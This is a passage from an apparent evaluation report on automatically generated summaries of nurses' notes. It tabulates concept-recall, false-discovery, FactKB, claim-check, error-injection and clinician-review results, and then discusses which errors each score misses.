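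| UMLS-Recall | 55%; 44% for the opening of the note at the same length | Does it keep more concepts than simple copying? | Negation, dose and timing; which omissions matter |
| UMLS-FDR | 21%; of 50 unmatched concepts checked by hand, 41 were correct rewording | How many concepts are new, and how many of those are wrong? | Errors about concepts that are in the note |
| Extractor | QuickUMLS 1.4; UMLS 2026AA; Jaccard 0.7; window 5; longest match; default semantic types; abbreviations expanded | Can someone else reproduce the concept scores? | – |
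| FactKB | Mean 0.74; 130 pairs over 512 tokens, scored in chunks | Does a classifier trained on news find the summaries consistent? | Omissions; where the error is |
| Claim check | Fact precision 96%; judge version and prompt on file | What share of statements does the judge find in the note? | Omissions |
| Error injection, correct pairs out of 40 | Claim check: negation 39, dose 37, drug 40, old finding 24. FactKB: 31, 22, 29, 21 | Which errors does each score detect? | Subtler errors that occur naturally |
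| Clinician sample | 100 random summaries, two clinicians each. Serious false statement in 5 (95% interval 2% to 11%); serious omission in 14 (9% to 22%). Kappa 0.60 and 0.45 | How often could a summary cause harm? | Rare errors |
| Correlation with clinicians' counts | UMLS-FDR and false statements: 0.18 (−0.02 to 0.36). UMLS-Recall and omissions: −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.23). Number of sentences and omissions: −0.33 | Can a score stand in for the clinicians? | Performance on another system's summaries |

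The hand check found that only 9 of the 50 unmatched concepts were unsupported, so about 4% of the summaries' concepts are likely to be inventions, not the 21% that the UMLS-FDR suggests. UMLS-Recall agrees with the clinicians about omissions, but barely better than a sentence count does.

No automatic score in the table reliably detects an old finding presented as current. The claim check and FactKB each ordered fewer than 27 of the 40 pairs correctly. Only the clinicians' review of 100 summaries covers that error, and even if they had found none, the true rate could still be 3%. The table does not cover mistakes in the nurse's note that the summary repeats, or things the nurse noticed but never wrote down. Finding those would take a second source, such as the drug chart or the patient.
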